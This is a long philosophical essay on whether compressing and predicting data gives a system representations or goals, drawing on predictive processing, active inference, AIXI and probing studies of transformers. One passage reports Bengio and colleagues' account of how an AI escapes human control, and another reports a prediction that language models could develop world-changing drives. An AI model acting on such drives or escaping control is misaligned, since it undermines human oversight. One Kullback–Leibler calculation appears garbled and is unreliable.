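Any two things that are not statistically independent carry information about each other, as smoke does about fire. A signal that conveys nearly as much useful information as its bits allow is much less likely than a mere correlation to arise by accident. Martínez (2025), in *The information-processing perspective on representation*, treats this efficiency as evidence that a signal exists to transmit information. He cites a study by Palmer and colleagues (2015) of ganglion cells, which carry signals out of the eye. The cells appeared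 to keep only the information about the past that helps predict the future, and Palmer and colleagues concluded that the cells represent the future.

The 2025 paper considers the complexity of the coders as well as rate and distortion. If neuroscientists tried to find where someone's brain represents that there is a car in front of her by looking for the neurons with the most information about cars, they would end up at the eye, because later processing can lose information about the scene but can't add any. On the account that Martínez takes from neuroscience, the later stages put the information into a form that a simple decoder can read. Similarly, the decimal numeral 37 makes it easy to see how many tens there are and hard to see the powers of two, while the binary version, 100101, does the reverse.

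Martínez calls the set of best compromises the representational surface. At any point on it, reducing one of the three quantities means increasing another. Its shape varies by task, and researchers have to discover it. If very simple coders already do well at a task, which some critics of internal representation believe is common in perception, representations add little there. Studying this surface seems a better way to argue about representations than appealing to intuitions, though measuring the complexity of a brain's coders is much harder than measuring the rate of a coin code.

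### Getting the world wrong

A belief can be false, so a theory of aboutness has to explain how a compressor's states could misrepresent something. Kiefer and Hohwy (2017), in *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models*, propose an explanation for brains that work by minimising prediction error. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and reduces its errors by adjusting its model or by acting. Its generative model maps possible causes to the input they would produce, and its recognition model maps the input back to likely causes.

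Kiefer and Hohwy compare the whole network to a map. A map represents a town because its layout resembles the town's and someone can use the resemblance to get around. A dot on the map stands for the station because of its position among the other marks. Likewise, the generative model represents the world by sharing some of its causal structure, and each part of the model gets its meaning from its place in the whole.

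They measure error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities for the same outcomes:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(h) log2 [q(h)/p(h)].

The divergence is the average number of bits wasted when outcomes follow q but the code was built for p, like the extra 0.168 bits a day in the rain record under a constant forecast of 0.7. In Kiefer and Hohwy's main example, the outcomes are hypotheses about the causes of an input, such as whether the dog is out for a walk or in its pen. Suppose the recognition model gives the walk a probability of 0.8, while the probability computed exactly from the generative model is 0.2. The divergence is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 bits.

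That figure measures misrepresentation inside the system, because it compares two of the system's own models. Both could represent the dog as out while it sleeps in the pen. Kiefer and Hohwy therefore add an external measure, the divergence between the generative model and the actual probabilities of the causes. The animal can't compute this divergence, but they expect the internal measure to track it over time, because sensory input keeps correcting the model.

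Kiefer and Hohwy also consider a simpler measure from 1983, which compares only the sensory inputs that the model predicts with those that actually occur. They reject it because two different networks of causes could produce exactly the same inputs. The same objection applies to any attempt to base aboutness on compression, because code length depends only on how well a system predicts its inputs. Kiefer and Hohwy think the chance of such a coincidence is negligible in real cases. That is believable for an animal with eyes, ears and limbs, but not for the rain program, because its single column of digits could have come from a bolt factory.

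Richer input also helps with the old puzzle of what a mental state represents. A sheep seen in bad light might trigger a state that responds equally to dogs, and it is unclear whether that state means "sheep" or "dog or sheep". Both hypotheses explain the blurry image equally well. But dogs and sheep move and sound different, so a model that separates them will predict better in the long run. Kiefer and Hohwy conclude that the "dog or sheep" hypothesis is a case of underfitting, an error in which a model averages over a real difference.

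Critics doubt that a divergence can supply content. Kirchhoff and Robertson, in *Enactivism and predictive processing*, accept that it measures information but deny that this is enough for representation. Two differently loaded dice have a divergence from each other, but neither misrepresents the other. The formula measures misrepresentation only if one set of probabilities is already about something. Kiefer and Hohwy also require a structure that resembles the world and that the system exploits, so their account of representation depends mostly on the resemblance and its use rather than on the information measure. *Moderate Predictive Processing* concludes that predictive processing lacks constraints strong enough to settle what its models represent.

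### Signals that evaluate

In a brain of this kind, much of the traffic consists of error signals. Figdor, in *Shannon + Friston = Content*, argues that these signals have content but do not represent anything. She starts from the philosopher Brian Skyrms's theory, on which the content of a signal is the way it changes the probabilities of different states of the world. Suppose fire and rain are the only possibilities and each has a probability of 0.5. Smoke then raises fire to 0.9 and lowers rain to 0.1. Skyrms writes the content of the smoke signal as a list with one number for each state:

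(log2(0.9/0.5), log2(0.1/0.5)) = (0.85, −2.32).

A signal that favoured rain equally strongly would have the content (−2.32, 0.85). Both signals supply about 0.53 bits of information (0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32), but their contents differ.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith objected that an animal needs to know how likely fire is now, not how much the probability has changed. Figdor answers that a predictive system already has expectations, so it can use a message about the change. A receiver that starts with a probability of 0.5 and gets a message of 0.85 multiplies 0.5 by 2^0.85 to get about 0.9. When everything goes as expected, the sender can save energy by sending nothing.

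According to Figdor, error signals evaluate the system's expectations by giving the size and direction of a mismatch. They have neither direction of fit, because an error signal is supposed to occur only where a match has failed. The signal can itself be inaccurate. If someone's hand misses a cup by five centimetres and the signal registers two, Figdor calls this an optimistic misevaluation. If it registers nine, the misevaluation is pessimistic and may lead the hand to overcorrect.

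Figdor disagrees with the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that an error signal represents that another representation is wrong and also carries an instruction to revise it. She replies that the instruction is optional, since a system may ignore a small error, and that "wrong" doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones. This second point is not decisive. An accountant's note that the till is eight pounds short gives the size and direction of the discrepancy, and it is still about the till. If the shortage is really ten pounds, the note is inaccurate. Figdor resists treating differences as a new kind of object for thoughts to be about, but the accountant's note doesn't seem to require one.

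Whichever of them is right, "evaluation" in this sense is not valuing, because an error signal could be perfectly accurate in a system to which nothing matters. Figdor separates the error signal from any further judgement that a situation is bad for the animal, and attributes that judgement to the generative model.

### What experimenters have found in trained networks

Much of the early evidence about compression in language models, including Delétang and colleagues' results on images and speech, concerns how much the models compress and provides little information about their internal states. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compared some thirty public language models and found a nearly linear relation between how few bits they needed to encode outside texts and how well they scored on twelve benchmarks. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) describes later work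 that uses compression to choose training data. These results support a link between compression and ability, but they don't establish that anything inside the models is about the world, because models with quite different internal states could get the same scores.

*Learning Is Forgetting* (Conklin and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal states of language models. It treats training as lossy compression, in which a model keeps the information that helps it predict the following text and discards the rest. The paper reports that pretraining brings models close to the theoretical limit on this trade-off, and that how close a model comes helps predict its benchmark scores. Martínez would count such efficiency in a brain as evidence that its signals are for transmitting information. We learn less from finding it in a language model, because engineers chose the training objective and already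 know what it rewards.

The most direct test is whether a predictor's states match what an ideal predictor would believe. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a hidden weather front is over a town. Rain falls on 80 per cent of days with a front and 10 per cent of days without one. After a rainy day, the probability of a front is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.05), or about 0.89. After a dry day, it is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.45), or about 0.18. This updated probability is a belief state. It summarises everything in the past record that helps predict the future, so it can contain more information than the chance of rain tomorrow.

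*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) used artificial data whose hidden causes the researchers knew exactly. One process, Mess3, moves among three hidden states and emits symbols with probabilities that depend on the state. A belief about which state the process is in consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The beliefs that an ideal observer could reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

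The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, only to predict the next symbol. They then recorded its residual stream, the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer, at every position in every input. A linear projection of the final layer's numbers onto two dimensions closely reproduced the fractal, even though the training had never included the hidden states or the triangle. Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) followed up in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, tracing how attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from earlier positions, approximates the belief updates.

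This is good evidence that training a network to predict can produce an organised internal summary of hidden causes, at least in small networks and artificial worlds. It is less clear that the summary is about those particular causes. Two hidden machines with different sets of states can emit symbols with exactly the same statistics, so a network trained on either could end up with the same geometry. The experimenters call the pattern a belief about their machine because they know which machine they used.

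### What decoding a variable shows

Experiments like this depend on a probe, a simple function that researchers fit to read a variable from a network's internal numbers. A successful linear probe shows that the network holds the information in a convenient form. The form matters because the input already contains all the information, and a sufficiently complicated decoder could compute the same beliefs from the raw symbols without the network. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes, and they should compare the results with those from an untrained network.

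A probe can't show that the network uses what the probe reads. Martínez raises the same problem for brain scans, where a pattern might be easy to decode by chance, or for unrelated reasons, even though no other part of the brain uses it. Researchers can test for use by changing the internal numbers so that the probe would read a different belief, then checking whether the network's predictions change as the new belief implies. If they do, the state works as a stand-in for the hidden cause in the network's processing, which is close to what Kiefer and Hohwy require of a representation. Even this test can't determine which of two statistically identical causes the state stands for. It also doesn't show that the network wants anything, since an accurate record of a weather front could be as useful to someone who hopes for rain as to someone who fears it.

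### Meaning that comes from users

The philosopher John Searle would say that the networks' states mean something only to the people who study them. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but uses a rule book to give sensible answers to questions written in Chinese, without understanding a word. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding, and that the symbols in a computer get their meaning from programmers and users. On this view, the rain program's 0.9 is about rain only because people interpret it that way.

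Compression alone does not answer this charge. The man in the room could shorten a Chinese text considerably by following the rules of arithmetic coding and still understand none of it. One reply is to connect the program to the world, for instance by wiring it to a rain gauge and a set of shutters. Searle considered a similar proposal, in which the symbols entering the room come from a television camera and the symbols leaving it move a robot's limbs, and answered that the man would still see only symbols.

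A better reply may be that Searle's argument concerns understanding, and something can be about the weather without understanding it. Tree rings carry information about past rainfall whether or not anyone reads them. But they can't be wrong about the rain, so they lack something that representation requires. Something must determine which of a system's states count as errors, and if its users don't, its history might.

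Teleosemantic theories take this route. They explain content by function, and function by the history that produced or preserved the system. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau appealed mainly to natural selection, and Fred Dretske to learning. A vervet monkey's leopard call is false when wind in a bush sets it off, even if no user interprets the call, because calls of that type survived by getting monkeys away from leopards.

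Rate-distortion accounts also need such a history. The code that stores every second coin toss and guesses the others is poor if every error counts equally, because it makes 250 errors when 110 is achievable. But it is perfect under a measure that ignores the odd-numbered tosses, and no shorter code could match it. Martínez accepts in a footnote that if theorists may choose the distortion measure freely, any information-processing system can come out as efficient under some measure, so they need an educated guess about the system's biological goals. He is content to call his account a version of teleosemantics.

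Someone could reply that the measure isn't a guess for trained networks, because training adjusted their weights to reduce code length, whatever observers later say. On a theory like Dretske's, that history might well give internal states a function, but it leaves their content less definite. A state in a language model that responds to mentions of Paris may have survived training because it helped to predict words, and the words follow regular patterns partly because of facts about Paris. The reduction in code length doesn't determine whether the state is about the city or only about the text, since the reduction is the same on both readings.

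### Whether aboutness brings a goal with it

If representation requires a function, and a function is a kind of purpose, then every system that represents may seem to have a goal. Martínez strengthens this impression by pointing out that his distortion measure is, apart from small differences, the same as a loss function in machine learning and a utility function in decision theory. All three score pairs of circumstances and responses.

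But having a function is different from having a goal. A calendar's makers gave it the function of showing the date, but it does nothing to bring about any outcome. A heart's function comes from natural selection, and people speak of an animal's goals only because the rest of its body behaves in organised ways. A state can get its function from a user, a training process or an evolutionary history without the system itself having an outcome that it acts to achieve.

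Whether a system that compresses its observations has a goal depends largely on what the response is. In Martínez's example of reaching for a cup, the circumstances are the cup's position and the response is a movement of the arm. A system that keeps the distortion low in this task has a goal in the least demanding sense, since its behaviour is organised to get the hand to the cup. The goal comes from the link between the signals and the arm, together with a measure that penalises missing. The same signals about the cup's position, compressed just as well, could guide an arm that had to avoid knocking the cup over.

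A system that only stores copies or makes forecasts can represent something without tending to influence it. If the rain program gained a gauge, a detailed model of fronts and a clear record of its errors, its states might be about the weather by any of these accounts, but it would still have no tendency to cause or prevent rain. The remaining candidate for a goal is accuracy, and whether the program could want accuracy depends on whether reducing prediction error is a form of wanting.

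## The view that minimising prediction error is a form of wanting

The rain program can reduce its errors only by moving its number towards the record. An animal can also act. If its skin is colder than its brain predicted, it can correct the prediction or walk into the sun. The neuroscientist Karl Friston built a theory of the brain around this choice, and the philosophers Andy Clark and Jakob Hohwy have defended versions of it. On their account, perception changes the brain's model to fit the world, action changes the world to fit the model, and both reduce prediction error. Friston calls this scheme active inference when it includes action.

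Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark claim in *Controlled Optimism* that goals and desires do not differ in any essential way from beliefs and predictions. If they are right, wanting doesn't need its own kind of mental state. In an example that Sun and Firestone quote in *The Dark Room Problem*, Clark treats the desire for a glass of water as a prediction that one is drinking water now. The prediction is false, so it produces error signals, and drinking gets rid of them.

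### Free energy

The quantity that perception and action both reduce is variational free energy. A brain can't observe the causes of its input directly, so alongside its generative model p it holds an approximate belief q about a hidden state s. After an observation o, the free energy is

F = KL(q(s)‖p(s|o)) − log2 p(o).

This is the formula in *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers*, with base-2 logarithms so that the answer is in bits. The divergence term measures how far the belief is from the one the model implies, given the observation. The other term is the surprise, the same −log2 p that gave the code length of a rainy day. A system with low average surprise could therefore store its observations in few bits. The divergence is never negative, so free energy is never less than the surprise. Friston uses free energy as a substitute for the surprise because computing the surprise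 directly usually means adding up too many possible causes.

In the example of the hidden weather front, rain had an overall probability of 0.45, so it carries 1.15 bits of surprise. If the system sees rain and still gives the front its initial probability of 0.5, the divergence adds 0.67 bits and the free energy is 1.82 bits. Once it raises that probability to the correct 0.89, the divergence is zero and the free energy falls to 1.15 bits. Updating the belief can't lower it further, so the system would have to revise the model to make rain less surprising, or do something that led to a less surprising observation.

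### A body that expects 37 degrees

In this theory, a preference is an observation that the model expects. Suppose an animal's model predicts its core temperature as a normal distribution with a mean of 37°C and a standard deviation of 0.5°C. A reading of 35°C is then about 11.5 bits more surprising than a reading of 37°C. The animal could remove the extra surprise by seeking warmth or by coming to expect 35°C.

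The result depends on how much weight the expectation has compared with new readings. Theorists express these weights as precisions, which are estimates of how reliable a prediction or a signal is. Suppose the expectation has the same weight as n earlier readings of 37 degrees, and all readings count equally. After k new readings of 35 degrees, a learner that averages its evidence expects (37n + 35k)/(n + k) degrees.

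| New readings of 35 | Expectation worth 10 readings | Expectation worth 1,000,000 readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.00 | 37.00 |
| 10 | 36.00 | 37.00 |
| 90 | 35.20 | 37.00 |
| 990 | 35.02 | 37.00 |

If the expectation of 37 degrees has little weight, the animal soon predicts 35 and has almost no error left. Its errors then no longer drive it towards warmth, even if the cold is killing it. If the expectation has more weight, the two-degree error persists until the temperature changes. An expectation acts as a goal only if it resists revision in this way and the error can produce action. The 37 then works much like a thermostat setting, and it is fair to ask in what sense it is still a prediction.

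Active inference describes planning in the same terms. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) quotes a summary by Millidge and colleagues, in which the agent assumes that it achieved its goals and infers which actions it most probably took. Suppose the animal's preferences give a probability of 0.99 to a reading of 37 and 0.01 to a reading of 35. It has a 10 per cent chance of reaching 37 if it stays where it is and a 90 per cent chance if it walks into the sun. The expected surprise is about 6.0 bits for staying and 0.7 bits for walking, so it walks. The full measure, expected free energy, also favours plans likely to provide useful information.

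The same arithmetic would send the animal into the cold if the 0.99 were assigned to 35. More generally, anyone can turn a list of utilities into expected observations by giving each outcome a probability proportional to 2 to the power of its utility. Minimising expected surprise then selects the same plan as maximising expected utility. The mathematics can therefore express almost any preference, but it doesn't supply one. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes the related point that an agent without preferences minimises free energy by modelling its surroundings accurately, while an agent with preferences also does so by getting the observations it prefers.

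### The dark room

If animals act only to reduce prediction error, they should apparently look for a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing in it would surprise them. Hunger doesn't explain why they would leave, because hunger in a dark room is easy to predict. The philosopher Colin Klein, quoted by Sun and Firestone, writes that "predicting hunger is not the same as being motivated by it".

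Friston usually answers that surprise depends on the model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes how unpredictable an input is in itself from how improbable it is under a particular agent's model. A person's model assigns a low probability to sitting in the dark for days. If it assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to spending a given hour that way, each such hour carries about 10 bits of surprise, however uneventful it is. A bat's model might assign a high probability to being in the same room.

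This explains why a person would leave the room, but only if the expectation of being elsewhere resists revision. Someone who revised it freely would stop being surprised by the room after a few weeks, just as the learner with the weak expectation came to predict 35 degrees.

Sun and Firestone accept that the answer explains why people leave the dark room, but they worry that it could explain anything. Skinner had tried to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. When the linguist Noam Chomsky pointed to activities that nobody rewards, such as talking to oneself, Skinner said that people reinforce themselves. Chomsky replied that this was either false or empty. Sun and Firestone think self-prediction has the same weakness. If people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds, no behaviour could count against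 the theory.

Van de Cruys and colleagues answer that the predictions are not arbitrary. Once theorists have specified an organism's body, surroundings and initial expectations, everything it does has to follow from minimising error over the long term. They argue that useful predictions are optimistic. An animal that still expects normal blood glucose during a famine will keep foraging. They also cite placebo treatments, in which a confident expectation of relief changes responses as far down as the spinal cord, and the effect varies when experimenters manipulate the subjects' confidence. The placebo results show that expectations can strongly affect the body, but not that wanting relief is the same as expecting it, since people in pain often want relief they don't expect.

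In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone reply that calling predictions "optimistic" reintroduces desires. A prediction is optimistic if it matches what someone wants, so a day of solitary meditation is an optimistic forecast for an ascetic and a pessimistic one for most other people. They also describe a Homeostatic Room, in which a drip and a thermostat meet every bodily need, and doubt that anyone would stay there either. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* also rejects this use of "optimism", although it dismisses the dark-room problem itself. An agent that sought out dark rooms would be optimistic in the same sense if its model predicted that it would occupy them.

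Pessimistic predictions are a harder case for the theory. Someone going out for the evening predicts that she will drink too much, so she carries less cash and asks her friends to watch her. If predictions motivate people to fulfil them, this one should make her drink more. An investor who expects a crash doesn't try to cause one, either. Van de Cruys and colleagues hold that a person's model includes expectations about when to act and when to update, so they could reply that the prediction about drinking might not motivate her to drink. But then predicting something isn't enough for wanting it, and whatever makes some predictions lead to action plays the role that philosophers normally give to desire.

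Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, give another explanation of why an agent would leave the dark room. If it minimises error over the long term, it will explore, because what it learns outside will improve its later predictions. Sun and Firestone object that nobody has specified how long the long term is. They add that people replay favourite songs from which they have nothing left to learn, and that a terminally ill patient may take an exciting trip with little time left to benefit from better predictions. *The Problems with Prediction* finds two concerns in the dark-room problem besides exploration. One is whether the theory has any empirical content when people apply it so widely, and the other is whether it can specify the surroundings that an organism acts to reach.

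### Changing the prediction instead

Klein's main objection doesn't depend on the dark room. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024) discuss it as the Humean challenge in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*. A starving creature whose only aim was to reduce prediction error could stop predicting that it eats when it is hungry. The creature would soon die, but the error would be gone, and changing the prediction might take less effort than finding food. The theory therefore has to explain why the creature eats instead of changing its prediction.

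One solution is to say that some predictions, such as "I drink when I'm thirsty", can't change. But people sometimes forgo water when they are thirsty, for instance because the water is unsafe or because they are fasting. Someone could add exceptions to the prediction, but Sun and Firestone ask how these got into a prediction that evidence can't revise, since nobody is born knowing the rules of a religious fast. They add that, with enough exceptions, the prediction would only describe people's behaviour after the fact.

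According to Kiverstein and colleagues, Clark's solution is to make resistance a matter of degree. Predictions that keep an animal alive are deeply ingrained and highly precise, while the precision of other predictions shifts with circumstances. Van de Cruys and colleagues apply this to hunger strikers, whose social or ideological expectations temporarily become more precise than their bodily ones. They also describe a child who sees herself as brilliant at maths. This expectation works like a goal until she discovers that she isn't brilliant and adjusts it, after which it works like a belief.

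Clark adds that his critics face the same problem, because a theory with separate utilities also has to explain why some outcomes have high utility for a person and others have little. This is a good reply to anyone who demands a complete account of where desires come from, but it helps less with predicting what people will do. Unless researchers can measure the precisions independently, they can say that the hunger striker's ideology outweighed her hunger only after she has refused to eat.

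Kiverstein and colleagues try to explain further where the precision comes from. Humans must keep their core temperature between about 36.5 and 37.5 degrees to stay alive. Because this temperature is normally stable, the brain can treat any deviation as reliable information, and correcting it takes priority over other actions. Researchers call such protected expectations first priors. Kiverstein and colleagues extend the idea to habits and skills, because many human motives, including thrill-seeking, conflict with biological needs. They also give a central role to feelings, which register whether a situation is good or bad for the creature and adjust the precision of its predictions. This makes the account more believable as a theory of desire, but mainly because it adds an evaluation of what matters to the creature.

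### One state in two roles

Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) argue in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* that a single prediction, however precise, can't act as both a belief and a desire at the same time. On the active-inference account, when a person reaches for a mug, her brain predicts that her hand is already there and gives little weight to the sensory evidence that it isn't. Precision is zero-sum, so the more weight the prediction has, the less the evidence can correct it. But people monitor their movements as they make them and adjust when something pushes the hand off course, which requires representing both where the hand is and where they want it. *Active inference and speech motor control* raises the same difficulty for any movement that needs correction from sensory feedback.

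The cold animal has the same problem. To choose how much warmth to seek, it needs to register that its temperature is 35 while retaining the target of 37, which takes two numbers rather than one. Yon and colleagues suggest that the theory could restore the distinction by separating predictions about the world from predictions about possible actions.

They also cite drug addiction, in which some people feel strongly compelled to take a drug they expect to be unrewarding. This is hard to describe with a single kind of state. A defender could answer that the person predicts taking the drug and separately predicts not enjoying it, but this again divides predictions into those that move people to act and those that don't.

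Many working models already separate beliefs from preferences. *Born to act* equates desire with prediction, yet it adds a preference parameter to account for value. In these models, beliefs and preferences are both probability distributions, but they have different roles, and learning normally revises beliefs towards the evidence while leaving preferences largely unchanged. The active inference claim that one kind of calculation can handle both may be right, but it is weaker than the claim that the brain has no desires apart from its beliefs.

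### Mental states or an as-if description

Friston applies the principle far beyond brains. According to Yon and colleagues, theorists can show that any plausible biological system, whether a brain, a bacterium or a birch tree, behaves *as though* it had a predictive model of its surroundings and acted to improve the model's fit. If behaving this way were enough for wanting, a birch would want things in the same sense as a person.

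Critics have asked what evidence could count against such a general principle. Friston and his colleagues often reply that the principle is a framework, and that only specific models within it can be tested. Sun and Firestone accept this, but point out that one can still test the further claim that the framework explains everything about the mind.

The as-if reading is also easy to satisfy in other frameworks. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) describe a system by the goal and beliefs that would make its behaviour optimal. They prove that every system has at least one such description, although it may be trivial. They deliberately leave open whether any of these systems is truly an agent. On Dennett's account, an observer must also ask whether the description improves her predictions, and for the rain program it does not.

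In *Carving teleology at its joints*, Beni and Friston (2024) try to use the theory itself to distinguish systems that have goals from systems that don't. Some systems reduce only their present free energy. Others can model the consequences of different actions, and so can also reduce the free energy they expect in the future. Beni and Friston attribute a human-like sense of agency only to the second kind, in which a goal is an intended future state that may or may not come about. They conclude that people, unlike the weather, can have goals.

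By this standard the rain program has no goals, because it predicts tomorrow's weather without modelling any action of its own. A simple thermostat doesn't meet the standard either, although it has a goal in the least demanding sense. The standard is sensible, and it depends on how a system works inside, specifically on what it models. But all of these systems minimise free energy, so minimising free energy can't be what distinguishes the ones that meet the standard.

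### Rewarding progress in compression

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber connects compression to goals without claiming that prediction is itself a kind of desire. He proposes rewarding an agent for compression progress, the amount by which learning shortens the code for its stored observations. If L₁ and L₂ are the code lengths of the same history before and after a learning step, the reward is L₁ − L₂.

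If an agent discovers that the rain in the 1,000-day record comes in spells, the compressed data shrink from 469 bits to about 379, so the agent earns a reward of about 90. If the reward also subtracted the extra bits needed to state the larger model, it would be about 80. The agent earns nothing for looking at the same record again, because it has no more order to find there.

Such an agent would have no reason to stay in a dark room, where it can already predict everything. It would also lose interest in television static, which is full of surprises but never becomes easier to compress. Its rewards come from data with regularities it can learn but hasn't yet learned. Van de Cruys and colleagues similarly say that people prefer rich environments partly because they expect to get better at reducing error there.

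To act on this reward, the agent also needs a controller, which chooses actions and learns which ones tend to lead to progress. The compressor only learns from whatever data arrive. Without the controller, it could make the same savings on the same data, but it would have no tendency to seek out more. With the controller, the agent has a goal in the least demanding sense, and that goal is about compression. The goal is narrow, because an agent with no other reward would leave the dark room to learn, but would look for food only if eating helped it learn more.

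The source of the goal also matters to people who build AI systems. Wen (2025) argues in *The Missing Reward* that agents that learn from their own experience still depend on people to design their rewards, and offers active inference as a way to reduce that dependence. But the method for turning utilities into probabilities suggests that a designer who no longer writes a reward still has to choose the agent's expected observations, or a process that will produce them.

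### Language models as unusual active-inference agents

Language models learn by reducing prediction error, and *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) asks how close this brings them to active inference. The paper compares training to perception, with the model receiving text instead of sensory input and adjusting itself to predict that text better. The input is strange by human standards, like a lifetime of overhearing conversations that switch every few minutes to different speakers, places and years. Someone listening to these would struggle to tell current events from fiction, and Kulveit and colleagues think this helps explain why language models present falsehoods as fact.

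They also argue that language models act. People carry out plans that a model wrote, other software uses its output, and its text ends up on web pages. Some of these effects later appear in the text used to train new models, so an output can in principle make the body of text more like the model's predictions.

Kulveit and colleagues argued that models in 2023 mostly lacked a way to perceive the effects of their actions. A new generation was trained only about once a year, and its training reflected little of the effect of earlier outputs. They expected this to change in three ways: later models would train on text that earlier ones had published, developers would fine-tune models on users' conversations, and some models would eventually learn continuously from their own outputs and users' responses. As the feedback loop tightened, they predicted, models would learn more about themselves,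 much as someone watching dozens of security cameras could find herself on the screens by waving. They also predicted that models would develop a drive to change the world to match their predictions, even if nobody tried to make them more like agents.

That last prediction has the same problem as the cold animal example. When the training text differs from a model's predictions, ordinary training revises the predictions, as with the learner that comes to expect 35 degrees. Nothing in this process holds any prediction fixed against the evidence. Feeding a model's outputs back into its training data would make some predictions come true, but this can happen without the predictions having been selected for that effect. To produce the drive that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the loop would also need something that favours changing the text over changing the model.

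Developers have since closed part of the loop by running language models as agents that issue a command, read the result and choose the next command, so the effects of an output return as input within seconds. They also train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, which strengthens the outputs that lead to success. Kulveit and colleagues had counted web search and reinforcement learning as minimal versions of the loop, and the newer systems go well beyond those. But this training selects actions by rewarding task completion. If the resulting agents have goals, that is evidence about the effects of rewarding a predictor for what its outputs achieve, and it doesn't show that reducing prediction error alone would have produced those goals.

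## The view that a predictor has no goals of its own

If ordinary training only moves predictions towards the data, a pure predictor has nothing that works like a desire. Many computer scientists and some philosophers accept this. Such a system may have states that work like beliefs, and these may be extremely accurate, but greater accuracy doesn't create desires. On this view, a system that predicted everything people write would have no more desires than the rain program does.

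### Expectations without an aim

The clearest example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. Hutter built it from two existing theories in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. Solomonoff's mixture predicts data from an unknown source, and decision theory specifies which actions to choose when the probabilities are known. AIXI uses the mixture to provide those probabilities.

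For each action a that it could take, the mixture S gives the probability of every observation o and reward r that might follow, given the history h. If the agent looks only one step ahead,

expected reward of a = Σ S(o, r | h, a) · r,

and it takes the action with the highest total. The full version adds up rewards over many future steps. It is uncomputable because the mixture is, but *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* describes a working approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, which uses a faster predictor and samples possible futures to find good actions.

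Suppose such an agent has to decide where to put a tray of seeds. It predicts that the tray will get wet with probability 0.3 outside and 0.02 inside.

| Reward of 1 for | Expected reward outside | Expected reward inside | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wet tray | 0.30 | 0.02 | Outside |
| A dry tray | 0.70 | 0.98 | Inside |
| Either | 1.00 | 1.00 | No preference |

The forecasts are the same in every row. With a constant reward, the agent still predicts what each action would do to the tray, but it has no basis for choosing between them. Without a reward or a rule for choosing actions, only the Solomonoff predictor remains.

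AIXI has to learn what earns reward. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), its mixture covers possible reward functions as well as possible environments, and gives the simpler ones more weight. AIXI's goal still comes from the step that picks the action with the most expected reward, not from the predictor. A Solomonoff predictor given a log of another agent's rewards would forecast them equally well without trying to increase them.

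AIXI therefore shows that even a perfect predictor needn't pursue any goal, but not that prediction and goal pursuit are separate in the systems people train. Hutter specified the two separately, whereas a neural network has no component labelled "goal" that an engineer could remove.

### Preferring one outcome to another

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, define a goal-directed agent as one that prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program qualifies because it prefers winning to losing, but an image classifier that learns by minimising code length doesn't, and neither does a language model trained only on human text. On their account, a classifier does have a preference if its designers count errors on one category twice.

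If the rain program counts each bit spent on a rainy day twice, its best forecast of rain rises from 0.1 to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or about 0.18. The increase comes from someone's decision that missing rain is worse than missing a dry day, not from the weather record. Ordinary code length requires no such decision, because forecasting the true rate gives the shortest average record.

The doubled weight is better described as a biased belief than as a preference, since the program would overstate the chance of rain but do nothing to cause or prevent it. The example still supports the claim Bengio and colleagues need, that fitting probabilities to data doesn't require anyone to choose a favourite outcome.

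The proposed "Scientist AI" would have a world model that generates causal theories to explain its data, and an inference machine that answers questions by averaging over those theories. As in Solomonoff's mixture, short theories that fit the data would get the most weight. A language model predicts what people write, but the Scientist AI would treat "someone wrote that the bank is safe" as an observation and "the bank is safe" as one possible cause of it. It could therefore predict that someone will write the sentence while assigning a low probability to the bank being safe.

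Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system escapes human control only if it combines intelligence, goals and affordances (ways of acting on the world). Their design tries to keep the intelligence and restrict the other two. The system would only compute answers, and it would start afresh with each query, so it couldn't carry a plan from one query to the next. They offered the design as a research plan and left open whether the methods they intended to use would scale. Those methods had worked only on specialised theories that a small network could write out. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

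### What learning from reward adds

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives a different reason for denying goals to predictors, based on how a system learned. He starts with Dretske's theory of action. When a bird learns to eat red pellets, learning links one of its internal states to pecking because that state occurs when red pellets are in view. For Dretske, this makes the pecking an action. Butlin objects that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, also meets this condition but doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. Training linked its internal response to pandas with the label "panda" because the response occurred when pandas were in the picture.

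Butlin thinks the difference is in the feedback. AlexNet receives the correct label for each picture, and its answer has no effect on which picture comes next. A reinforcement learner receives only a number, the reward, and its action helps determine the situation it faces next. To do well, it often has to give up a small reward now for a larger one later.

Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, shows how a system can come to do this. The learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in state s. After each action it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the error

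R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

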